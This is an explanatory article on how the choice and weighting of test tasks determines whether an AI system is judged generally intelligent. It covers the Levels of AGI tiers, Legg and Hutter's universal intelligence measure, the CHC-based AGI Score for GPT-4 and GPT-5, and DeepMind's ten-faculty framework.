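# Choosing the tasks that decide whether an AI system counts as general

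## Why a claim of generality depends on a list of tasks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can handle roughly the whole range of intellectual tasks that people handle. Narrow systems do one kind of task. A chess program plays chess, and AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind model, predicts the shapes of proteins. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who came up with it independently in 2001 and later co-founded DeepMind. The term has since appeared in company charters and contracts. *AGI Defined*, a newsletter article from the early ChatGPT period, described a contract that allowed OpenAI to withhold from its partner Microsoft any model that attained AGI.

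Legg defines AGI as a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Neither definition lists the many tasks it covers. Nobody can test a system on all of them, so a tester picks some and infers from the results how the system would do on the rest.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge AGI claims, strongly criticizes inferring generality from performance on a set of tasks. It argues that the performance is only as general as the set, and that the party making the claim chooses the set and can enlarge or narrow it afterwards. The paper acknowledges a reasonable objection: if a system does expert-level work across a wide range of paid jobs, asking for further proof of generality starts to look like metaphysics. But calling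 the range wide is already a claim about which jobs someone tried.

### The parts of a test

The *task universe* is all the tasks the claim covers, and the *battery* is the set of tasks the system is given, along with the rules for scoring them. A *weight* sets how much a task, or group of tasks, counts toward the total. A *threshold* is the score, or the share of tasks passed, needed to earn a label, and a *tier* is the label itself, such as "Competent". *Ecological validity* is how closely performance on the test matches performance in the real setting the test represents. *Construct validity* is how well the test measures the ability it is named after.

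In a driving test, the universe is every journey the new driver will ever make, the battery is half an hour on the road plus a theory paper, and the tier is the licence. If the road test takes place on a dry afternoon, its ecological validity for night driving in the rain is doubtful. If candidates can pass the theory paper by being good at multiple choice, it has a construct validity problem.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, a theoretical preprint, puts the dependence on the task list into a formula. Let $\mu$ be a probability distribution over tasks $\tau$, and let $\Pi(\tau, A; B)$ be the performance of system $A$ on task $\tau$ within a budget $B$ of computing, time and tools. The generality of $A$ is then its expected performance on a task drawn from $\mu$:

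$$G_\mu(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[\Pi(\tau, A; B)\right]$$

The formula requires a distribution $\mu$, so for Majumdar a claim of AGI that names no distribution is undefined rather than false. In an actual test battery, the task weights serve as $\mu$, so doubling the weight of the coding tasks amounts to assuming a universe with more coding in it.

Majumdar also argues that arbitrarily small changes to the task distribution can make a system lose its AGI status. Small changes matter little, at least when the score is a simple average. If scores run from 0 to 1, moving 1% of the probability from some tasks to others changes the average by at most 0.01, so a system would lose its label only if its average was already within 0.01 of the threshold. The practical concern is large shifts, such as leaving out a whole kind of work.

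### The Levels of AGI scheme

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024, in *Position*) is an influential attempt by Google DeepMind researchers to grade generality. The researchers first circulated it in 2023 and revised it in September 2025. It separates performance from generality, which people often confuse. *Performance*, or depth, is how well a system does on a given task compared with people. *Generality*, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level of performance.

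| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples, as the authors rated them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
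| 4. Exceptional ("Virtuoso" in the first version) | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

The percentiles compare a system with people who have the skill in question. For English writing, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. This sets a higher bar than a comparison with all adults would. Suppose one adult in ten can program, and every programmer beats every non-programmer at programming. The median programmer is then at the 95th percentile of all adults, so a system at that level could be "Competent" compared with programmers and close to the top compared with all adults. For their own tests, Burnell and colleagues later proposed using a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education instead.

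A general system earns a tier by reaching that tier's performance on most tasks. A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and may well be Expert or Superhuman on a few. Morris and colleagues applied this rule to the chatbots of September 2023. They judged them Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated the chatbots "Emerging AGI" overall.

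That rating of the 2023 chatbots was an informed judgement, made without a fixed list of tasks to test them on. The paper calls its placement of systems approximate and notes that unambiguous classification would need a standard benchmark, which did not exist. Later percentages, such as the 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5 in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), come from a different scheme with its own tasks.

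The choice of tasks matters even when rating a narrow system. "Levels of AGI" rates DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because it draws better than most people can. The paper adds that it may only be Competent in ordinary use, since most users cannot write the prompts that bring out its best work. The same software would therefore land in different tiers depending on whether specialists or the public wrote the test prompts.

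*Defining AI Agents*, a survey of agent evaluations (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), reports an objection from *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) that the scheme grades performance finely but classes every system as either "narrow" or "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead use five steps of breadth: a single task, one family of related tasks, several different domains, the majority of human cognitive domains, and all human cognitive domains. These steps better describe a system that is broad but patchy. They still require a list, because someone has to specify the domains before anyone can count a majority of them.

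### Three questions without answers

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled which tasks make up the generality criterion, what proportion of them a system must master, or whether some tasks are compulsory. They decline to propose a benchmark because they consider developing one immensely complex and think it needs people from many organisations and disciplines.

"Levels of AGI" recommends tasks that resemble things people value in real life and that together cover language, mathematics and logic, spatial reasoning, social skills, creativity and the learning of new skills. It says physical tasks add to a system's generality but are not required for AGI. This advice narrows the choice, but two testers could follow it and still choose almost entirely different tasks.

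The paper is inconsistent about what proportion of tasks a system must pass. Its levels require a minimum performance on "most" tasks, and a later passage grants a tier to a system that passes "the majority" of the benchmark. A few lines later, the paper stops short of naming a figure such as 90%, but predicts "a very high percentage", probably below 100% because individual people's abilities are uneven too. On a battery of 100 tasks, a bare majority is 51 and a very high percentage might be 95. A system that passes 70 would be Competent under the first standard but not the second.

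Whether any tasks should be compulsory is just as unsettled. The paper calls metacognitive abilities, such as learning a new task or knowing when to ask a human for help, key prerequisites for generality. That sounds like a requirement, but the paper's discussion of testing lists the same point as an open question. A system that fails at learning new skills would lose only one point if that were one item among 100, but would miss the tier if it were compulsory.

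In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues, a team that includes Morris and Legg, set out ten mental faculties and a testing procedure in which test items are kept from developers and people take the same tests as the machines. They are stricter than the 2023 scheme about which abilities are required, holding that a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. The team was still building the tests. It found large gaps in the existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and said it was working with academics to fill them.

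### Refuting a tier is easier than proving one

Morris and colleagues write that a tester can show a system is not an AGI at a given level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately. No list of successes can prove that a system is an AGI at that level, because the full set of tasks is impossible to enumerate and the system might fail the next one tried.

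A single failure refutes the claim that a system has reached a tier if that tier requires *every* ordinary human task. If it requires only *most* tasks, a critic has to find a great many failures or show that the failed task was compulsory. The asymmetry is therefore hard to reconcile with the "most tasks" rule in the same paper. Legg, one of its co-authors, has since described a test without this problem. In Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he imagines a suite of tasks with known typical human performance, and says that a system that fails any one of them does not meet his definition.

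Generality is hard to prove partly for statistical reasons. Suppose a tester draws 300 tasks at random from the universe of tasks and the system passes them all. A system that fails 1% of the universe would still pass all 300 about one time in twenty ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). The perfect score is good evidence against failure rates well above 1% but weak evidence against lower ones, and in a universe of a million tasks, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 failed tasks. In practice the evidence is weaker, because the calculation assumes a random draw and nobody has a complete list of human tasks to draw from.

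### A benchmark that keeps growing

Morris and colleagues respond by proposing a "living benchmark", a set of tasks with an agreed procedure for generating and accepting new ones. A system that passes most of it, including the tasks testers have added, has reached the tier "for practical purposes". It might still fail some test, but at some point the remaining failures are too specialised or odd to matter.

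Legg had given much the same answer to Dwarkesh Patel in an October 2023 podcast interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. He said that no set of tasks will ever cover everything people can do, but that a machine is an AGI for all practical purposes if people try and fail to come up with a new task where it performs below human level. His 2025 version has two stages. The system first has to pass the standard suite, perhaps thousands of tests. A team then gets one to a few months to look for an ordinary cognitive task that the system fails, and may inspect its internals.

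A major advantage of letting a hostile team choose the tasks is that the claimant no longer controls the list. A company can prepare for a published set of tests, but it is much harder to prepare for tasks the team has yet to invent. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* (2026) goes further and has a judge design several days of computer-based work for the system or a skilled professional. With either method, the verdict depends on who looks for failures and how hard they look. If a team finds none in two months, failures may be rare, or the team may have been small and made up entirely of programmers.

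A growing list also makes percentages hard to interpret. Suppose a tier requires a system to pass 90% of tasks, and a system passes 92 of 100. Testers then add 20 tasks, each chosen because the system fails it. Its score drops to 92 out of 120, or 77%, so it loses its tier even though it hasn't changed. The added tasks are good evidence that the system has failures but don't reliably show how common they are, so it would be sensible to report them separately from the original sample.

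*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues for abandoning performance-based definitions because an evaluation would have to cover an ever larger set of tasks. It proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead, but a tester would still have to choose those tasks.

### One model and four lists

An invented example shows how much a claim of generality depends on the list of tasks. Suppose a model passes 36 of 40 short desk tasks, 8 of 40 long projects and 1 of 20 physical tasks, and every task counts equally.

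| Tasks on the list | Passed | More than half? | At least 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short desk tasks only | 36 of 40 (90%) | Pass | Pass |
| Short desk tasks and physical work | 37 of 60 (62%) | Pass | Fail |
| Short desk tasks and long projects | 44 of 80 (55%) | Pass | Fail |
| All three | 45 of 100 (45%) | Fail | Fail |

The weights can also change the result. If each group counts equally, no matter how many tasks it contains, the combined score for desk tasks and physical work is the average of 90% and 5%. That is 47.5%, which turns a pass into a fail.

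Anyone who builds such a battery, or judges a claim that rests on one, faces a series of choices. The first is which universe of tasks to draw from. It could be every possible environment, a map of human mental abilities, or the work people do for a living, in which case the designer must also decide whether to count tasks or whole jobs. The designer then has to decide how to draw a sample that resembles real work, and whether to include physical work and projects that take days or have no fixed answer. After that, the designer has to decide how much weight to give rare but high-stakes tasks, what rule turns the scores into a tier, and how to keep developers from training their systems for the test.

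## Testing on every possible environment, weighted by simplicity

One way to avoid arguing over which tasks belong in a battery is to include all of them. Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines a score that covers every task a computer could simulate and weights them by a formula. They criticised earlier proposals for leaving the choice of tasks open. Under one of these, researchers would invent tests and add them to a common pool, which is close to the living benchmark that Legg co-proposed sixteen years later.

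Under the informal definition behind this test, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals in many different environments. The mathematics makes each part of that definition exact.

### Building the measure

An *agent* is whatever takes the test, and an *environment* is whatever the agent has to deal with, such as a game or a puzzle. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a number called the *reward*, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. The environment determines what earns reward, so a full description of an environment also describes the task.

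In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins each turn, and the agent earns a dollar if it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins strongly favour heads, guessing two is better, and a capable agent would work this out after some turns and switch.

Write $\pi$ for the agent, $\nu$ for the environment and $r_i$ for the reward on turn $i$. The agent's performance in the environment is its expected total reward:

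$$V^{\pi}_{\nu} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right] \le 1$$

Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. This keeps the sum finite and means they don't have to choose how much early rewards count relative to late ones, because each environment's rewards already include that weighting.

They then include every *computable* environment, meaning every one that a program could simulate, even if its behaviour involves chance. There are infinitely many of these, and infinitely many equal weights would add up to either zero or infinity, so some environments have to count more than others.

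Legg and Hutter choose the weights using Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on it. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ gives the same four numbers for $k = 1$ to $4$ and then 58. Test designers mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

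The measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, written $K$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given string. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a long string of random digits has high complexity because usually no program much shorter than the string can produce it. The complexity of an environment, $K(\nu)$, is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Program lengths depend on the language, so the definition needs a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program.

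Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, since a bit has two possible values. The resulting weights, $2^{-K(\nu)}$, are a version of the *universal prior*. The agent's *universal intelligence* is its weighted performance over the set $E$ of all the admitted environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu \in E} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

This has the same form as Majumdar's formula for generality, with the universal prior as the distribution over tasks.

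The agent with the highest possible score is *AIXI*, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. It starts with the universal prior, updates the probability of each environment as observations come in, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. AIXI can't run on any real computer, and nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every input.

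The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it fails at everything except chess. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions earned reward scores higher, since it can exploit some regularity in almost any environment. An agent that plans two turns ahead scores higher still. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a playground slide, where resting at the bottom earns a little reward each turn and sliding down earns much more. Climbing the slide earns no reward, so an agent that considers only the next reward rarely climbs.

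### Why simplicity and not difficulty

A tester cannot give hard environments more weight than easy ones, though that might seem fairer, because there is no limit to how hard environments can get, and weights that kept rising with difficulty would add up to infinity. The tester could make the weights fall with difficulty instead, but Legg and Hutter reject this too, because complexity is not the same as difficulty.

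Legg and Hutter describe a very complicated environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. The agent has little hope of predicting what it will observe, but it can't fail. They call a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex, so this environment is easy despite its complexity. Occam's razor, however, concerns which descriptions of the world an agent should consider likely, including the parts that don't affect its reward. A test that rewards correct use of the razor must therefore give more weight to environments with simple descriptions, whether they are easy or hard. Some of these are very hard, such as Go, which has short rules but takes years to learn to play well.

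Under the halving rule, an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of 1/1,048,576, which is 1,024 times smaller. Losing 0.01 of reward in the 10-bit environment lowers an agent's total score by more than perfect scores in ten of the 20-bit environments would raise it.

Complex environments far outnumber simple ones, so they can still matter as a group. But the weights of all environments add up to no more than 1, so some finite list of environments has all but, say, 0.01 of the total weight. The score over all environments is therefore within 0.01 of a score on that finite list, and which environments are on the list depends on the reference machine.

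### Two agents and two machines

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain how the choice of machine affects the weights. A machine that resembles the programming language Lisp gives more weight to environments built from lists, because their descriptions are short on that machine, and one that resembles Prolog, a language for logic, gives more weight to environments built from logical rules for the same reason.

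Suppose agent A earns 0.9 in a list environment and 0.2 in a rule environment, and agent B earns the reverse. On the Lisp-like machine, the list environment takes 5 bits to describe and the rule environment takes 10. On the Prolog-like machine, these lengths are swapped. Counting only these two environments, the scores are:

| Reference machine | Weight of list environment | Weight of rule environment | Agent A | Agent B |
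|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisp-like | 1/32 | 1/1,024 | 0.028 | 0.007 |
| Prolog-like | 1/1,024 | 1/32 | 0.007 | 0.028 |

Neither agent has changed, but each machine puts a different one ahead by a factor of about four.

The invariance theorem limits this effect. Any universal machine can simulate any other by running a fixed translation program, so switching machines changes complexities by at most a constant number of bits. A few bits hardly matter when measuring the complexity of long strings, but complexity is an exponent in the formula for $\Upsilon$, so a shift of 5 bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by 32. If one environment's complexity rises by 5 bits and another's falls by 5, their relative weight changes by a factor of 1,024.

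Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the ranking of agents can depend on the choice of machine. They suggest sticking to simple machines, and expect the choice among these to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. They also say nobody has found an elegant way to single out one machine.

### How a bad prior defeats AIXI

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if it uses a badly chosen universal prior and the tester measures it with a different one.

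The proof starts with a terrible *policy*, or rule for choosing actions. A computable policy can score as close to the minimum as desired, because a program can store the worst agent's first moves in a table. Leike and Hutter discount later rewards, so what happens after those moves barely affects the score.

Leike and Hutter then construct a trap environment. It behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the terrible policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. They give the trap so much weight that AIXI assigns it, for example, a 99% probability. AIXI then expects less than 0.01 from deviating, because the reward is almost certainly zero and at most 1 otherwise. It therefore follows the policy whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Leike and Hutter set this threshold low enough that AIXI follows the policy throughout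 the moves that matter.

AIXI never learns that the threat is false, because the trap and the ordinary mixture differ only after AIXI deviates. As long as it obeys, nothing it observes can lower the trap's probability. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*.

A tester can also keep AIXI unchanged and choose the weights so that it scores badly. Suppose 99% of the weight is on an environment that gives zero reward forever if the agent's first move matches AIXI's, and full reward forever otherwise. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while some other agents score at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also show that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score very close to the maximum on a suitable machine.

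These priors are obviously contrived, and Leike and Hutter say the machines behind them should count as unnatural, but it is harder to exclude such machines with a formal rule. One idea is to require that a candidate machine and an agreed machine can each imitate the other using a short program. With the threshold at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs no more than 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, although the ordinary machine can need many more to imitate the dogmatic one if the imposed policy is complicated. Someone would also still have to choose the agreed machine. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller to find natural machines by seeing which ones others can imitate with the shortest programs, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution.

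### A version that runs on a computer

The worst case doesn't show how an ordinary machine would behave. Legg and Veness tested an ordinary machine by building a computable approximation of $\Upsilon$, which they call the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

Legg and Veness chose BF, a language with eight commands, and added a ninth that writes a random symbol. They generated programs at random, treated each as an environment, and averaged the rewards that an agent collected across them. Long programs are less likely to come up by chance, so the sampling favours simple environments without anyone having to compute $K$. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a turn, and programs that had no command to read the agent's actions or no command to write output.

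In the sample Legg and Veness examined, almost 40% of programs were 10 symbols or shorter, but a significant share had 20 or more. Programs shorter than 5 symbols did little of interest, while many of those around 30 symbols long looked incomprehensible to the two researchers. So the weighting did not reduce the test to trivial environments.

They ranked six kinds of agent. In trials of 100,000 turns the order, from worst to best, was:

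- Random, which acts at random and scores zero
- Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action and ignores observations
- Q(0), a standard learning algorithm
- Q(λ), a more general version of Q(0)
- HLQ(λ), which also adjusts its own learning rate
- MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI

Legg and Veness had expected this order. However, MC-AIXI learns slowly and ranked lower in shorter trials, so the choice of trial length can also affect the ranking.

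The results barely changed when Legg and Veness altered the number of symbols or swapped the order of rewards and observations. This is mildly reassuring, but they tested only variants of a single machine, and they describe their evidence as one data point. Checking that agents rank as expected is also a limited test of construct validity, because it only works for agents whose ranking people already think they know.

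### Is a simple world more likely?

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski object to the weighting itself. They argue that "simplicity" is vague and that they know of no serious reason to think simpler environments are more likely to be real. They note that learning theory justifies preferring simple hypotheses without assuming the truth is simple. A learner may therefore have good reason to try simple hypotheses first even in a complicated world.

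Kolmogorov complexity removes the vagueness, at least once someone has fixed the machine. The other objection is harder to answer, but some decline in weight is unavoidable. Only finitely many environments have descriptions shorter than any given length, so weights with a finite total must eventually shrink as descriptions get longer. But they don't have to halve with every extra bit. A tester could put most of the weight on environments with thousand-bit descriptions, and the weights would still be valid.

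One way to test without weights is to call an agent better than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent ever beats another by this standard. If two agents behave differently in a way that matters, some environment rewards the first one's choice and punishes the second's, and another does the opposite.

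*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) replaces the weights with an election in which each environment votes for the agent that earned more reward in it. A mathematical object called an ultrafilter specifies which groups of environments are large enough to win. The tester has to choose the ultrafilter and the list of voters, and different choices can produce different winners. Ultrafilters that don't let a single environment decide every election are impossible to write down explicitly.

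In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) prove that, under weak technical conditions, any weighted measure of performance across environments equals performance in one particular environment, up to a constant factor. Such an environment could select another at random at the start, using the weights as probabilities, and run it from then on without the agent being told which one was selected. The agent's average reward there would match its weighted average across all the environments. On this view, choosing the weights amounts to designing one very large task.

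### Symmetry and difficulty as remedies

An agent can score points on some measures without doing anything useful, because many environments give rewards whatever the agent does or happen to favour a fixed habit. A *symmetric* prior corrects this by pairing each environment with a mirror image that has the same weight but turns rewards into punishments. Legg and Veness did this with a single bit at the start of each program, as the computer scientists José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe had suggested.

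An agent that ignores its rewards acts identically in both versions, so its gains and losses cancel and it scores zero. This prevents the do-nothing agent from ranking first. Alexander and colleagues prove that two natural ways of defining this symmetry are equivalent, which makes it a cleaner requirement to impose on a machine. But if agents A and B each do as well in the mirror images as in the originals, the choice of machine still determines which one scores higher.

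Hernández-Orallo had already taken a different approach, grading test items by difficulty. His C-test, developed with Neus Minaya-Collado in 1998, asks people or machines to complete sequences of letters. For example, a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g and has a complexity of 12. Complexity is a reasonable guide to difficulty here because the whole task is to find the pattern, whereas in an interactive environment the pattern may have nothing to do with the reward.

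The C-test replaces $K$ with Leonid Levin's measure, which counts a program's running time as well as its length and which a computer can calculate. Each item has one explanation much simpler than any alternative, which makes the answers less sensitive to the choice of machine. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (Halmes, 2013), a master's thesis that Hernández-Orallo supervised, reports that scores on the test are closely related to IQ. With items graded by difficulty, a tester could report the hardest level an agent handles reliably instead of a single weighted total.

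The C-test requires a lot of computation. Legg and Veness note that finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program required running more than 2 trillion programs. They also object that completing sequences gives the agent no chance to explore, since its answers never affect what it sees next. The test covers one kind of task well, but a claim of generality would need evidence from many others.

### Where the choice of tasks goes

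It is unclear how well people would do on a universal test. Legg and Hutter admit that the human brain is quite specialised for processing information from the senses, and that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. Legg and Veness describe an experiment by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which people did no better than simple Q-learning in small artificial environments. Legg and Veness suspect that the simple random patterns in those environments suited algorithms better than people. An agent could therefore match people on such a test and still be unable to do most of what people can do.

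Legg and Veness consider closing this gap by choosing a different machine. A very simple machine favours small mathematical and logical problems, much like those in some IQ tests. A more complex one could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics. For agents meant to work in the real world, they say the best complex machine would resemble that world closely enough that each challenge is as likely in the test as in reality.

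To build that machine, a designer would have to know what challenges the world presents and how often. That is a list of tasks with weights, which the theory was meant to make unnecessary. The designer still chooses the tasks, but does so by choosing the machine and making smaller decisions, such as which programs to discard and how long each trial should last.

A tester who publishes the machine and the sampling rules in advance can't quietly drop a kind of task after seeing the results, and other people can draw new tasks from the same source. The measure also gives credit for learning quickly from experience, which the AI researcher François Chollet later made central to his account of intelligence. But the theory of computation doesn't determine how much arithmetic should count relative to conversation. If a claim is about the range of things people can do, the designer has to get those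 weights from studying people.

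## Drawing the tasks from a map of human mental abilities

Psychologists have measured differences in people's mental abilities for more than a century and have sorted those abilities into maps. A test designer can build a battery by writing tasks for each ability on such a map. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors did this in *A Definition of AGI*, which defines an AGI as an AI with at least the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult's mind.

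### How factor analysis produces the map

Hendrycks and his co-authors started from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The evidence for it comes mainly from *factor analysis*, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well.

Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, mental rotation and paper folding. Scores on the two verbal tests correlate at 0.7, and so do scores on the two spatial tests, but any verbal test correlates with any spatial test at only 0.3. A simple explanation is that each pair draws on a shared ability, or *factor*. A person's standardised score on test $i$ is then

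$$x_i = \lambda f + e_i$$

where $f$ is the person's level on the factor, $\lambda$ is how strongly the test depends on it, and $e_i$ is everything peculiar to that test. Two tests of the same factor correlate at $\lambda^2$, so $\lambda^2 = 0.7$. Tests of different factors correlate at $\lambda^2\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the correlation between the factors themselves, so $\varphi = 0.3/0.7 \approx 0.43$. People with strong verbal ability therefore tend to have strong spatial ability too, and a more general factor could explain why.

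Repeating this analysis on many tests produced a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow abilities such as finding a path through a maze at the bottom. By the 2000s, almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give one-to-one had moved towards designs that fit CHC. *A Definition of AGI* describes CHC, which the paper's co-author Kevin McGrew helped develop, as the best-validated model of human intelligence. CHC has critics within psychology, and the paper refers readers to Wasserman (2019) and to Canivez and Youngstrom (2019) but doesn't discuss their arguments.

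### From the map to a list of tasks

The battery has ten domains, each worth 10% of an "AGI Score". The domains don't exactly match the theory's broad abilities. "Speed", for example, combines three broad CHC abilities, so those three share 10% of the score. Some tasks come from elsewhere in psychology or were added for machines. The appendices list no matching narrow ability for theory of mind (working out what other people believe), planning, avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements) or having a natural synthetic voice. Together these are worth 10 points out of 100.

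Each domain is divided into narrower abilities, each worth a set number of points. On-the-spot reasoning has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for theory of mind, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. The adaptation task is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule, learns only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes without warning. A test-taker who makes fewer than 15 errors earns the point. In one long-term memory task, the test-taker is given a new 3,000-word story and, after 48 hours' worth of other experience, answers questions about the plot in a separate session.

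There is no fixed set of questions. The paper describes each task, gives examples, and often names an existing test with a pass mark:

| Ability | Points | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 2 | Top grade in two of physics, chemistry and biology on Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take |
| Arithmetic | 2 | Over 95% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems |
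| Induction | 4 | 90th percentile of people on Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion test, for full marks |
| Avoiding hallucinations | 4 | Hallucination rate under 5% on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, without web search |

Passing a named test usually isn't enough. The grader should also try reworded or similar questions, in case the developer trained the model on the originals.

Anyone can do this grading by hand, and different graders may publish different totals. This lets graders switch to better tests as they appear, and a developer can't simply train on one published file of questions. But it makes small differences in the total hard to interpret. A natural-sounding voice is worth 2 points and smooth conversation 1, so two graders who disagree only about how a model sounds can end up 3 points apart.

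### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

*A Definition of AGI* scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58%.

| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
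| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scores 29 of the 30 points in the three domains closest to school subjects and 28 of the 70 points in the other domains. This is a *jagged profile*, a pattern of strengths and weaknesses very different from the human one.

A third of the 30-point gain came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it could not handle images or sound. The battery has a separate domain for each of these senses, and they also account for 8 of the 10 working-memory points and half of the induction points. A system that handles only text therefore cannot score above 70%, however well it reasons.

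Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Users work around this by putting whole documents into a model's prompt or having it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and give no memory credit for them, because they think the workarounds hide a weakness that shows up once a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

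The framework by Burnell and colleagues also has ten parts, but it draws on more kinds of evidence, including experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. Eight of the parts are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions, which include planning and suppressing habitual responses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each require several basic faculties working together.

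The team asks for several tasks per faculty, each aimed at a specific ability. The tasks should vary in difficulty and format, because a system can do unusually well or badly on multiple-choice questions for reasons unrelated to the ability. They should also be held out from developers, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. A large sample of people then takes the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The system's score for each faculty is the percentage of those people it outperforms. The ten percentages form a profile and are not added together.

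The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems. To get tests for real ones, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, offered $200,000 in prizes for new benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues explained in the announcement that the contest covered learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries closed on 16 April 2026, and the organisers planned to announce the results on 1 June.

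One entrant's post, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), describes a test of executive functions in which models schedule employees' shifts. Optimisation software finds the best possible schedule, and each model gets a score from 0 to 100 based on how its own schedule compares. The problems range from 105 to 3,360 slots to fill.

| Model | Average | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 84.2 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 |
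| GPT-5.4 | 71.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71.1 | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.1 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 |

GPT-5.4 came second on average but last of these four on the large problems, where Claude Opus 4.6 came second. Even within one narrow ability, the ranking depends on how hard the designer makes the tasks. The framework also still needs a lot of work, since these scores compare models against a perfect schedule and can't place a model in a human distribution until people take the test too.

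### Choosing the people to compare with

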